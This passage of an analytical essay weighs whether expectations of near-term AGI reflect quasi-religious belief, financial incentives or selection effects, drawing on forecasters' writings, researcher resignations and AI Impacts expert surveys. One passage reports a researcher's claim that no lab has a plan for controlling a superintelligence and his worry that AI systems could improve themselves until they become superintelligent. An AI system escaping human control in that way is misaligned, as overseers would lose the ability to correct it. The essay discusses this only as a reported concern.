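
Heaven's description fits a machine that can do everything better than it fits AGI in the narrower sense, whose arrival outsiders could check.

Timing is another supposed sign of faith. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) cites scholars who point out that many effective altruists and rationalists (members of a movement for clearer reasoning) were debating AI's risks long before the topic was mainstream. A belief in the end of the world should appear before the technical results, but so should foresight. Epidemiologists, for example, worried about a pandemic long before 2020. The early date does make it less likely that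 these people started believing for the money.

Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (Balwit, 2026) that AI researchers joke about "building God" but that nobody she has met means it literally. She says they want a phrase that matches the scale of what they expect. She denies that they are filling a gap left by religion, and describes them as mostly lapsed or never religious, but she concedes that the community has ended up with "many of the working parts of a faith".

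Balwit has an obvious interest in the matter, but Geraci agrees with her that the AI workforce is largely secular. They draw opposite conclusions from this. Geraci told Fauria that human beings are inherently religious, and that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have pushed aside ordinary approaches to transcendence. He thus treats a secular workforce as evidence of a substitute religion, though a devout workforce would presumably have counted as evidence of religion too. Critics who accuse believers of holding an irrefutable theory need to make sure their own can be refuted. Geraci's idea would be testable if it predicted, for instance, that researchers who had lost their faith would expect AGI sooner than equally informed colleagues who still go to church.

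### Why religious language proves little

If AGI really were five years away and a group of engineers had good evidence of it, they would probably talk about the end of an era, terrible dangers, the defeat of disease and how little time was left. They would sound much like the people these critics describe. Since such talk is likely whether or not AGI is near, hearing it should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

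People have used religious language about real technologies before. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said that the bomb's successful first test had brought to mind a line of Hindu scripture about the destroyer of worlds. Climate science also has parallels with religion, including a fall from innocence, prophets, deadlines and, in carbon offsets, something like the sale of indulgences, but these parallels have no bearing on whether the oceans are warming.

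The resemblance to religious belief is still a reason for a little suspicion. A promise of eternal life will attract believers whether or not it is true, so false promises of this kind will spread more widely than false claims about ordinary subjects. Claims about immortality therefore need particularly careful checking. This applies much less to a forecast that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032, because few people find that prospect spiritually appealing.

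In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) tried to examine such talk systematically. They collected discussions from six Reddit forums, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity, by searching for phrases under four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, AI prophecies, and prayer or ritual. For each theme they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums and up to ten comments on each post, for a total of 2,051 texts.

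They then had a language model pull out the "religious or spiritual points" in each text, which gave 7,857 short statements. A clustering program repeatedly merged the statements closest in meaning until 29 groups remained. The researchers matched these groups with parts of a religion, such as prophets, miracles and life after death, and concluded that new belief systems are developing around AI.

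The study shows that some people discuss AI in religious terms, and it maps the themes they use. It cannot measure how common this is, because the researchers collected only discussions containing phrases such as "worship AI" and "Church of AI". They argue that the religious framing arose organically from the users, but their search terms guaranteed that they would find it.

The search also picked up people who weren't believers. A sceptic who complains about an "AI cult" would match one of the phrases, and so might someone who asks a chatbot for life advice. One user in the sample called the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds", which is usually an insult. A better study would take a random sample of posts about AGI and count how many treat it as sacred. To test rationality, it would also have to follow the same users over time and check whether they changed their minds when the evidence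 changed.

### When Prophecy Fails

The best-known study of people whose prophecy failed is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a woman living near Chicago, announced that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. She said a flying saucer would rescue the faithful before it came. The psychologists and their assistants joined her small group, pretending to believe.

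According to the book, the group waited through the night and no saucer came. Shortly before five in the morning, Martin received a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts.

Festinger and his colleagues explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false, and can ease the pain by persuading others, since a belief feels more likely to be true when more people share it. The researchers expected believers to respond this way only if they were deeply convinced, had done something for the belief that was hard to undo, and had one another's support after the prediction failed. The prediction also had to be specific enough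 for events to refute it clearly.

Critics of AI forecasters rely on this story, often without naming it, when they say that believers will respond to a missed date by setting another and preaching harder. But Thomas Kelly, in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), compared the book with newly unsealed archival material and found its central claims false. The group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. After the prediction failed, Martin recanted, the efforts to convert people soon stopped, and the group broke up.

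Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the events they were supposed to observe. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority within the group. He later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. If so, the researchers partly caused what the book presents as the believers' natural reaction.

People do not always abandon failed prophecies. Martin gave up her prediction of a flood but spent decades afterwards passing on messages from spiritual beings, the prediction's supposed source. The followers of the New York preacher William Miller, a larger group, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Many of them left the movement in disappointment. A minority decided that the date had been correct but that the event had taken place in heaven, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

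The Millerites suggest a less dramatic explanation for why believers seem stubborn. When a prophecy fails, the people who lose faith leave, and the most committed remain. A visitor who met only the remaining members would think the failure had strengthened everyone's belief, even if no one had become more confident.

The same selection effect can mislead anyone who studies AI forecasters. Most experts grew cautious after the early predictions failed. A critic in 1980 who looked only at people still naming dates would have found a very stubborn group, because those who had changed their minds had stopped making forecasts.

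Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a list of dates predicted for the end of the world. Every date on the list that has passed was wrong. This is less informative than it seems about predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. That problem doesn't arise for predictions of AGI that leaves people alive. But the record of earlier AI predictions is more relevant to AGI, and it is also bad.

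Believers differ a great deal in how they have responded to evidence. The charge of dogma fits Kurzweil fairly well, because his date has not moved, but it fits Geoffrey Hinton badly. Fauria compares Hinton to a modern-day prophet, but he used to think AGI was decades away and changed his mind late in life, which is at least unusual for a prophet. AI 2027 has published revisions to its dates, and these give critics better evidence to examine than religious metaphors do.

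### Whether our time is special

A secular version of the comparison is that people may expect AGI in their lifetime because they want to live at an important moment. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer extends Copernicus's lesson that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe to our place in time. He argues that we should not believe we live in a special period without extraordinary evidence, because nearly everyone has a strong natural tendency to overrate the importance of the present.

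He supports this with a calculation. Human beings have existed for about 250,000 years, and he supposes that they will last for another 50,000. A long human life takes up 100 of those 300,000 years. If a world-changing event were equally likely to fall in any year, the chance that it would fall within a given lifetime would be

100 / 300,000 ≈ 0.033%

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom deBoer had named among the offenders, corrected deBoer's figure of 0.33% in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, but his more serious objection was to the principle itself. He proposed testing it on past occasions when humanity came close to disaster. The most dangerous of these were surely in the nuclear age, which covers about 80 of the past 250,000 years. This would be an astonishing coincidence if all years were alike, but people can only destroy the world, or build AGI, after they have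 developed the technology.

Alexander's reply also counts people instead of years. About 117 billion people have ever been born, and about 8 billion of them are alive now:

8 billion / 117 billion ≈ 7%

This is 200 times deBoer's corrected figure. There is a case for counting people, since a century with billions of them should produce more inventions than one with a few million. But the two calculations cover different periods. DeBoer included 50,000 years of the future, while the 117 billion includes only people already born. If births continued at about 130 million a year for 50,000 years, they would add 6.5 trillion people, and those alive today would make up only about 0.12% of the total.

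DeBoer's own calculation also needs an adjustment. AGI did not arrive during the first 250,000 years, so it could arrive only in the remaining 50,000. The chance that it arrives in the next 100 years is then 0.2%, six times his corrected figure.

Such a figure is a prior, the probability someone assigns before considering specific evidence. The table shows how strong the evidence for AGI in our time would have to be, expressed as a likelihood ratio, to raise each prior to 50%.

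| What is counted | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years, past and future | 0.033% | about 3,000 |
| People, past and future | 0.12% | about 830 |
| Future years only | 0.2% | about 500 |
| People born so far | 7% | about 14 |

All four methods assume the event will happen at some point, and the first three depend heavily on a guess about how long humanity will last. If people had only 5,000 years left instead of 50,000, the chance for the next 100 years would rise tenfold, to 2%. A prior this sensitive to a guess is a weak basis for confidence in either direction.

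Even a likelihood ratio of 3,000 is sometimes easy to find. A newspaper that prints the winning lottery numbers reports a result that had odds of millions to one against it. Readers rightly believe the report because the paper would almost never have printed those numbers if they had not won. Evidence for an improbable claim must be unlikely to appear if the claim is false, but it can otherwise be ordinary.

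It is harder to say whether anyone has such evidence about AGI. Computers that can write software distinguish our century from nearly all earlier ones. Like Alexander's nuclear example, this answers deBoer's calculation as far as the past is concerned, but it does much less to show that AGI will come this century rather than later. If AGI were still two centuries away, people in the 2020s might have computers as impressive as ours and be as excited about them. To settle the question, a forecaster would need to know how the last years before AGI differ from a false start, and the only examples so far are false starts.

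Priors like these can therefore show that a feeling of living in important times is not evidence, and that a person who is 90% confident of AGI by 2030 needs specific evidence. They cannot invalidate that evidence once someone has produced it. In 1930 deBoer's calculation would have given a physicist a negligible chance of living to see nuclear weapons, which arrived fifteen years later.

In his rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer argues that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones. He adds that Alexander's reasoning would have given people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much cause to think their own times extraordinary. That isn't quite right if we count people, since about one billion were alive in the 1810s out of roughly 100 billion born by then, or about 1%. And people who thought the 1810s extraordinary had a good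 case, because the Industrial Revolution was under way. But the rejoinder does show that a time can be extraordinary without containing the particular event someone predicted.

DeBoer says that nearly everyone wants their own time to matter, and he accuses a long list of people of this, including Kurzweil, Altman, the economist Robin Hanson and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. But if he is right, sceptics want it too, so the desire alone cannot explain why some people expect AGI soon and others do not. He would have to show that believers want it more.

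The two men have continued to argue. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, a response to another of Alexander's posts, deBoer described everyone as waiting around for "the AI rapture". He has also publicly offered Alexander a bet on AI's economic effects. The bet is more useful than the insult because it requires both sides to say in advance what would count as losing.

### The comfort of an ordinary future

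Believers can make the same psychological charge against skeptics, since it is pleasant to expect that life will go on as usual. A lawyer with twenty years of experience, a mortgage and two children at school has good reason to hope that AI will not soon do legal work better than she does. If she concludes that the forecasts are all hype, she doesn't have to change her plans or worry about her children's future. Fear of death, which Epstein uses to explain the hope for a digital heaven, could equally lead someone to dismiss a warning that AI might kill everyone.

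DeBoer could answer that his view is less comforting. The title of his rejoinder presents life in a mundane universe as something people have to learn, and such a life may well disappoint someone who is bored or hoping to live forever. Which future is more comforting probably depends on the person. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, while Hinton told Fauria that he is trying to "wake people up" to the risks.

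This makes comfort a poor explanation for anyone's forecast unless there is independent evidence of what that person wants. Even with such evidence, wishes may influence forecasts less than critics assume. In the predictions that AI Impacts analysed, older people did not expect AI any sooner than younger people did.

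## Money: the charge of economic dependence and the researchers who resigned

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, made the financial case against short timelines in *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay she posted on LessWrong in July 2019. She began with an AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation.

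### How money could shorten a timeline

Anyone who asks for a large sum has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if it can succeed soon. Optimists therefore raise more money than pessimists, whether or not they are right. Taylor's example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain by 2019. Nobody had done so by then, but by her account his Human Brain Project got 1.3 billion euros from the European Union.

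Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to create AI with computers that ran many processors at once. It alarmed the American computer industry. A group of companies set up a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department started a large programme that was to include self-steering tanks. The Japanese project missed many of its ambitious goals. Taylor quoted a 1992 New York Times article in which some American computer scientists said privately that their colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more government support.

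She heard the same fear in conversations about AGI. People told her that others, such as DeepMind or China, would soon build it carelessly, so the careful people had to build it first. Milan_Griffes (2019) picked out this passage when sharing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Seven years later, Jacob Coxon described a similar belief among his colleagues at Anthropic. In the resignation post quoted by Financial Express (2026), he wrote that they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves despite the risk. This belief justifies their jobs, which is a reason to check it carefully, but it would be sensible if their rivals really were careless and close to building AGI.

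Taylor thought AI researchers also protected short timelines by how they treated critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods then popular could not produce AGI, his colleagues at MIT did not dare be seen having lunch with him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter that a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, seemed to share his doubts about it. Some researchers replied that criticism was easy and asked for his solutions. Taylor objected that if nobody may doubt one route to AGI without proposing another, the public will keep hearing reasons to expect AGI soon.

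She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people arrive at a convenient conclusion without noticing why, and did not think most of these people were lying on purpose. But she still used the word "scam" and wrote that people were being duped into believing a lie.

The examples show that exaggeration can attract money, but not how far money changed anyone's forecast of AGI. Taylor also wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for expecting AGI soon had convinced her. She already thought those arguments were bad, and she used the incentives to explain why other people accepted them. Vavova's rule requires a reason to suspect error that is independent of the disputed question, and Taylor's case only partly met that condition.

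### The replies to Taylor

The blogger Scott Alexander replied under Taylor's essay that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people she criticised were professors. He also thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. Such an essay shouldn't change anyone's mind if a clever writer can produce one whichever way the bias runs.

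Taylor answered that she could not have made an equally good case for the opposite bias without lying. She added that courts still hear evidence even though lawyers can argue for anything. Another commenter said nonprofits had the problem too, since a think tank or university becomes more valuable when people believe that a new technology brings great dangers and that they need expert guidance.

In another reply, a commenter questioned whether the field leaned towards short timelines at all. The commenter wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among researchers and that many associated short ones with hype. Those who had lived through an "AI winter", a period when funding collapsed after inflated promises, were especially afraid of causing another. The public record supports this reply, as Hinton, Hassabis and Brooks had all recently said that AGI was far off or delayed.

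Taylor and this commenter could both have been right, because they were describing people funded by different sources. A founder has to excite investors, while a professor has to satisfy reviewers who remember the last round of broken promises, and may gain more by sounding cautious. Alexander suggested measuring the two pressures by asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would provide better evidence than either essay.

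One of Taylor's examples was Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist who had criticised Marcus. But Lipton wrote to say that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus, who disliked the excitement over deep learning but spoke optimistically about AGI in the fairly near future. Taylor added a note saying that she was accusing these critics only of following norms that sustained short timelines, not of promoting such timelines themselves.

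The commenters also discussed the secrecy that had prompted the essay. Some defended it by pointing to early nuclear weapons research, when public discussion of whether a bomb was possible could have helped someone build one. But outsiders can be wrong to assume that a secret reason must be a good one. One commenter gave the example of the American Space Shuttle. Its official justification did not make sense, so the Soviet Union inferred that it must have a hidden purpose and built a copy. Someone else proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding, so that outsiders could at least score the forecasts later.

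Six years after the essay, one participant returned to admit having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. This person wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. But the admission was about AI's usefulness, and the participant added that "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what the boosters saw coming. The forecast that Taylor mocked, of AGI within 20 years, runs until 2039.

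### Who gains from which belief

People with a financial interest in AI do not all profit from the same belief, and some profit from doubt.

| Who | Belief that pays | Statement that would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads raising capital | AGI is near and will be profitable | AGI is decades away, or their own company should stop |
| Employees with shares | The company's value will rise | Their employer is acting irresponsibly |
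| Safety nonprofits | AGI is near and dangerous | The danger is small or distant |
| Professional sceptics | Current AI is overrated | The systems are better than they had claimed |

The charge is most plausible against company heads. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is tilting many of the debates about AI's effects on society. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Market estimates put the sale at up to $100 billion and the company's value at about $2 trillion. Investors would not pay that much if they expected the company's product to stay about as useful as it is today, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a strong motive to say that far more powerful AI is close.

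Company heads do sometimes say things that seem to cost them money. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would be ill-advised to go public that year, and gave safety concerns as his main reason. Globes leaves open whether he had planned the delay anyway. Amodei has called for slower development but is going ahead with Anthropic's own public offering. A slowdown across all companies would hurt Anthropic less than stopping alone, so his call is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears.

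Employees have the same interest on a smaller scale. According to Financial Express, 1,386 people at leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that society may need the option to buy time. A person who cared only about the share price would probably not have signed. But signing risks little, especially when Amodei and other senior people have signed too, and the statement asked the American government to support work on ways to slow down without asking the signatories themselves to stop.

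AI safety nonprofits need donors who are worried about AI. Critics of MIRI say that it pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000, and that donations would stop if either announced that AI was safe. Defenders of the two men reply that AI companies pay comparable salaries plus shares, so anyone who could work at one gives up money by working at MIRI.

Yudkowsky has given two further answers. He says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to change his mind freely. He also says that he has redirected MIRI twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been paying him to build powerful AI as fast as possible, that making it safe might be a separate problem. Two decades later he announced that research would not solve that problem in time, and MIRI moved from research towards warning the public. In 2001 he was risking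 his funding, which is good evidence that he was not simply saying what his backer paid for. The later change is weaker evidence, because MIRI's donors pay for alarm and the change made his message more alarming.

Sceptics have books and newsletters to sell. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote *The AI Con*, and Marcus has written several books about what current AI gets wrong. It would be awkward for either of them to announce that the systems were as capable as the companies claimed. Neither is likely to have become a sceptic for the money, since both were criticising AI well before it was a popular subject. A reader who accepts that defence should also accept it from AI company employees who expected AGI before they joined.

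Someone who already expects AI to transform the economy may sensibly buy shares in AI companies. Owning those shares may bias them, but it is also some evidence that they believe what they say.

### What Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, spoke out even though he stood to lose money by doing so. That would be surprising if people claimed to expect AGI soon only because it pays. He left in April 2024 after losing trust in how OpenAI's leaders would handle superintelligence, and later led the AI 2027 forecast. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from speaking about his concerns.

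A departing employee who refuses to sign an exit agreement usually loses a few weeks' or months' severance pay. OpenAI went further and threatened people who did not sign with the loss of vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it.

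He did not lose his equity. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it. People who say he sacrificed his fortune are therefore wrong, but his refusal is still informative, because when he refused he thought it might cost him nearly everything he had.

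His refusal is also evidence against the idea that a salary had produced his opinions. He had already given up the salary when he faced the choice, and signing would have protected his shares, so if money had been guiding him, he would have signed and kept quiet.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares vest only after six. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up shares he had not yet earned, as many people do when they leave a job early. Mills does not give their value. She contrasts him with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

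Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. If she is right, Coxon's post may have made him richer. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. Neither seems likely to raise the value of a company that sells better models every few months.

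The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. His estimate of the danger, above 10% within a decade, got most of the attention. More awkwardly for his employer, he also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control, and was not clearly on track to find one (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He later explained that he considered the risk from present models low but worried that AI systems would improve themselves until they became superintelligent, a process he said was going faster than Anthropic had expected.

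Hubinger said this while Anthropic was paying him and preparing to sell shares. If insiders simply said whatever helped their employer, we would not expect an employee to announce that there is no plan. Still, he may have risked little by saying it. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that its chief executive said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. An employee would have taken a greater risk by saying the same at a company whose head disagreed, such as the chip-maker Nvidia, where Jensen Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Hubinger's statement also makes his own field of research look badly in need of money.

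### Did Coxon believe it before he was paid?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, took the resignation at face value at first but later changed his mind. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the industry with his views already formed and chose when to go public. He accepts that Coxon is a capable researcher and that his fear seems heartfelt, but he objects that the press portrayed him as a programmer alarmed by his own work.

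Most of Goertzel's evidence is about the years before Coxon joined OpenAI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, which has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of the Good Ventures Foundation, whose founders are the largest funders of effective altruism. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". He adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

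Coxon's account supports the claim that the fear came first. He told Hindustan Times that reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school shaped how he saw the world. He also spent time with rationalists in London after university.

The idea that Coxon joined the industry to change it from inside fits his career less well. At OpenAI he worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, which makes systems more capable. A friend told him this work could be dangerous for the world and tried to persuade him to leave it, but failed. A former colleague, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon says he had assumed that governments would slow the technology down if necessary. A committed activist could have hidden his views for three years, but would have had little reason to hide them from a friend who shared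 them.

Goertzel also finds the timing of the resignation suspicious. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. That network did spread his message quickly, which helps explain why more than 100 million people saw the post but has no bearing on whether it was right. Goertzel has an interest too, since he is trying to build AGI and has reason to dislike a campaign to slow it down.

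If Goertzel is right, his account also helps to clear Coxon of the financial charge, because a salary that began in 2023 cannot have caused a belief that Coxon already held in 2021. But this defence covers only what Coxon believed before he took the job. He seems to have believed then that AI was dangerous, and Bostrom's book does not say that AGI is close. Coxon says that AI improved at mathematics much faster than he expected during his time in the industry, which suggests that his timeline became shorter while he was being paid. During that time he also saw new models before the public did. Even if the dates rule out pay as the cause of his fear, they do not help to show whether pay or evidence caused his timeline.

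### Six weeks, four months and the question of expertise

Critics also dispute how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He says four months, but Tenbarge, citing a post by the technology critic Ed Zitron, says about six weeks, "or at most a few months". If the shorter figure were correct, he would have left about four and a half months before his shares were due to vest, and the detail that made his sacrifice striking would be wrong.

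A short stay would also weaken his claims about Anthropic, because six weeks is not long to learn what a company's senior people privately fear. It would weaken his claims about the technology much less, since he had worked on pretraining for about three years in all, mostly at OpenAI.

In Prospect, Philip Ball finds it odd that the resignation of a "junior researcher" could start a political panic. He describes both Coxon and Hubinger as foot soldiers, and is dismayed that so few journalists asked where their claims came from and that most seemed to assume the people who make a technology must know best. Ball quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and adds that critics of the industry are ignored or pigeonholed as sceptics. Bender wants many kinds of expertise in the debate.

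Ball is right that Coxon has no special authority on human extinction. Training language models teaches little about how governments would respond to a dangerous machine, or how such a machine would kill everyone. But much of what Coxon wrote was about what his colleagues believe, which a junior researcher is well placed to report. Descriptions of Hubinger's rank differ, and Stanciuc calls him a serving executive. More senior people have said similar things. Days before the resignation, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

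Bender's complaint applies better to dates. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He told WIRED the consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity", and said he was quoting his colleagues at Anthropic. Anyone who counts Coxon and each of those colleagues separately may be counting one opinion several times. Experts from outside the companies could help judge whether that opinion is sound, although linguists and historians of technology also have no proven record of predicting when AGI will arrive.

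### What a costly resignation is evidence of

People rarely give up a large sum to support a claim they think is false, so a costly resignation is strong evidence against the cynical version of the financial charge, that insiders don't believe what they say. Someone who resigns at such a cost is closer to the expert with nothing to gain in the likelihood-ratio example.

The milder version, that money has influenced what people sincerely believe, is harder to test this way. An employee could absorb a belief at a company that rewards it and still hold it after leaving. People who resign also continue to have incentives. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work in the vein of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and an organisation of that kind depends on donors who think the subject is urgent. Coxon has also become famous. A commenter in the argument about MIRI's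 salaries said that motivated reasoning is often about preserving a coherent story about oneself, and that people will sacrifice a lot for that. Someone who sees himself as telling the truth about AI might give up shares to keep seeing himself that way.

Sincere people can also be badly wrong. In 1844, some of William Miller's followers left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return before winter. Their sacrifice proved that they were sincere, but it didn't make the prediction any more likely to be true. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million likewise doesn't help us judge whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2048. Evidence of that has to come from what he knows and how well he has forecast before.

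A list of resignations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people on it left for different reasons and made different sacrifices. The one compiled by NDTV includes two researchers whom OpenAI fired, as well as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike's complaint is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, and he soon took another job in the industry, at Anthropic. Such lists also miss researchers who quietly leave an AI company because progress has been disappointing, since they don't write posts that 100 million people read. Lists of dramatic resignations will therefore include far more frightened researchers than disappointed ones, whatever the proportions inside the companies.

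The same kind of selection affects who joins. Suppose that 10% of talented young mathematicians expect AGI soon, and that each of them is nine times as likely as one of the others to take a job at an AI company. That 10% will then supply as many recruits as the other 90%, so half the recruits will expect AGI soon before they are paid anything. It will look as if their salaries persuaded them, even though they already held the belief when they joined.

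Coxon fits this pattern. He read Bostrom at school, was amazed by GPT-3 as he finished his degree, and took a job at OpenAI, which had made it. Three of the six members of his International Mathematical Olympiad team ended up at AI companies. Such early interest may reflect good judgement, since people who took GPT-3 seriously in 2020 were right that it mattered. It may also reflect a taste for dramatic ideas, and people with that taste would have joined AI companies whether or not AGI was near.

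To separate selection from the effect of the job, researchers could ask applicants for their timelines before AI companies decide whom to hire, then ask again a year later and compare the people who were hired with those who narrowly missed out. If the two groups still agreed, pay, colleagues and access to unreleased models would not be making much difference. If the new employees now gave earlier dates than the others, at least one of those three would be having an effect, but it would take further evidence to tell which.

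## Who expects AGI soon: surveys and social ties

If pay, faith or friendship were the main reason some people expect AGI soon, equally informed people without those influences should predict much later dates. Surveys are the easiest way to check this, because many people answer the same question.

### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish research on AI. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which will exist when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds, so the answers can be compared over time.

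The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The third covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses, making it the largest survey of its kind, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies.

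| When AI Impacts asked | Responses | 50% chance that machines can do every task (HLMI) | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

By these figures, AI researchers as a group did not expect HLMI soon, since in December 2024 their HLMI date was still about 18 years away. But they considered an early arrival possible, and in 2023 they put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. People who think AGI is likely within a few years are a minority among AI researchers.

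The HLMI date hardly changed in six years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the first analysis of the 2022 survey, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2023 the date was more than a decade earlier. People who respond to evidence should revise their forecasts this way, sharply after a surprising result and only slightly in quieter years.

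The wider sample could explain some of the change in 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed authors from four more venues. It is unlikely to explain the next change, because the 2024 survey again covered six venues and the date still moved five years earlier. Conformity is harder to rule out, because the researchers who saw ChatGPT also saw their colleagues become excited about it, and either experience could have changed their answers.

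A 10% response rate leaves plenty of room for selection bias. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but that comparison can't show whether people fascinated by AGI are more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few employees of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Critics most want to explain what these insiders believe, but the surveys provide the least information about them.

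### How wording changes the date

Any occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. The two dates in the table should therefore be close together, but in the latest survey they are 56 years apart.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation does not fit the question, which asks when every occupation will be *automatable* and tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The word "occupation" may make people imagine a particular surgeon or plumber, with all the awkward parts of the job, while "task" suggests something a computer might already do.

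The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI will reach 50%, and asks others how likely HLMI is by a given year. Logically the answers should match, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is about as much as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023.

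The year 2042 is a calculated estimate, not simply the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts take three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fit a smooth curve to them, and then combine everyone's curves. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. Their average is 35%, but the middle answer is only 10%, so a few confident people can have a large effect on the average.

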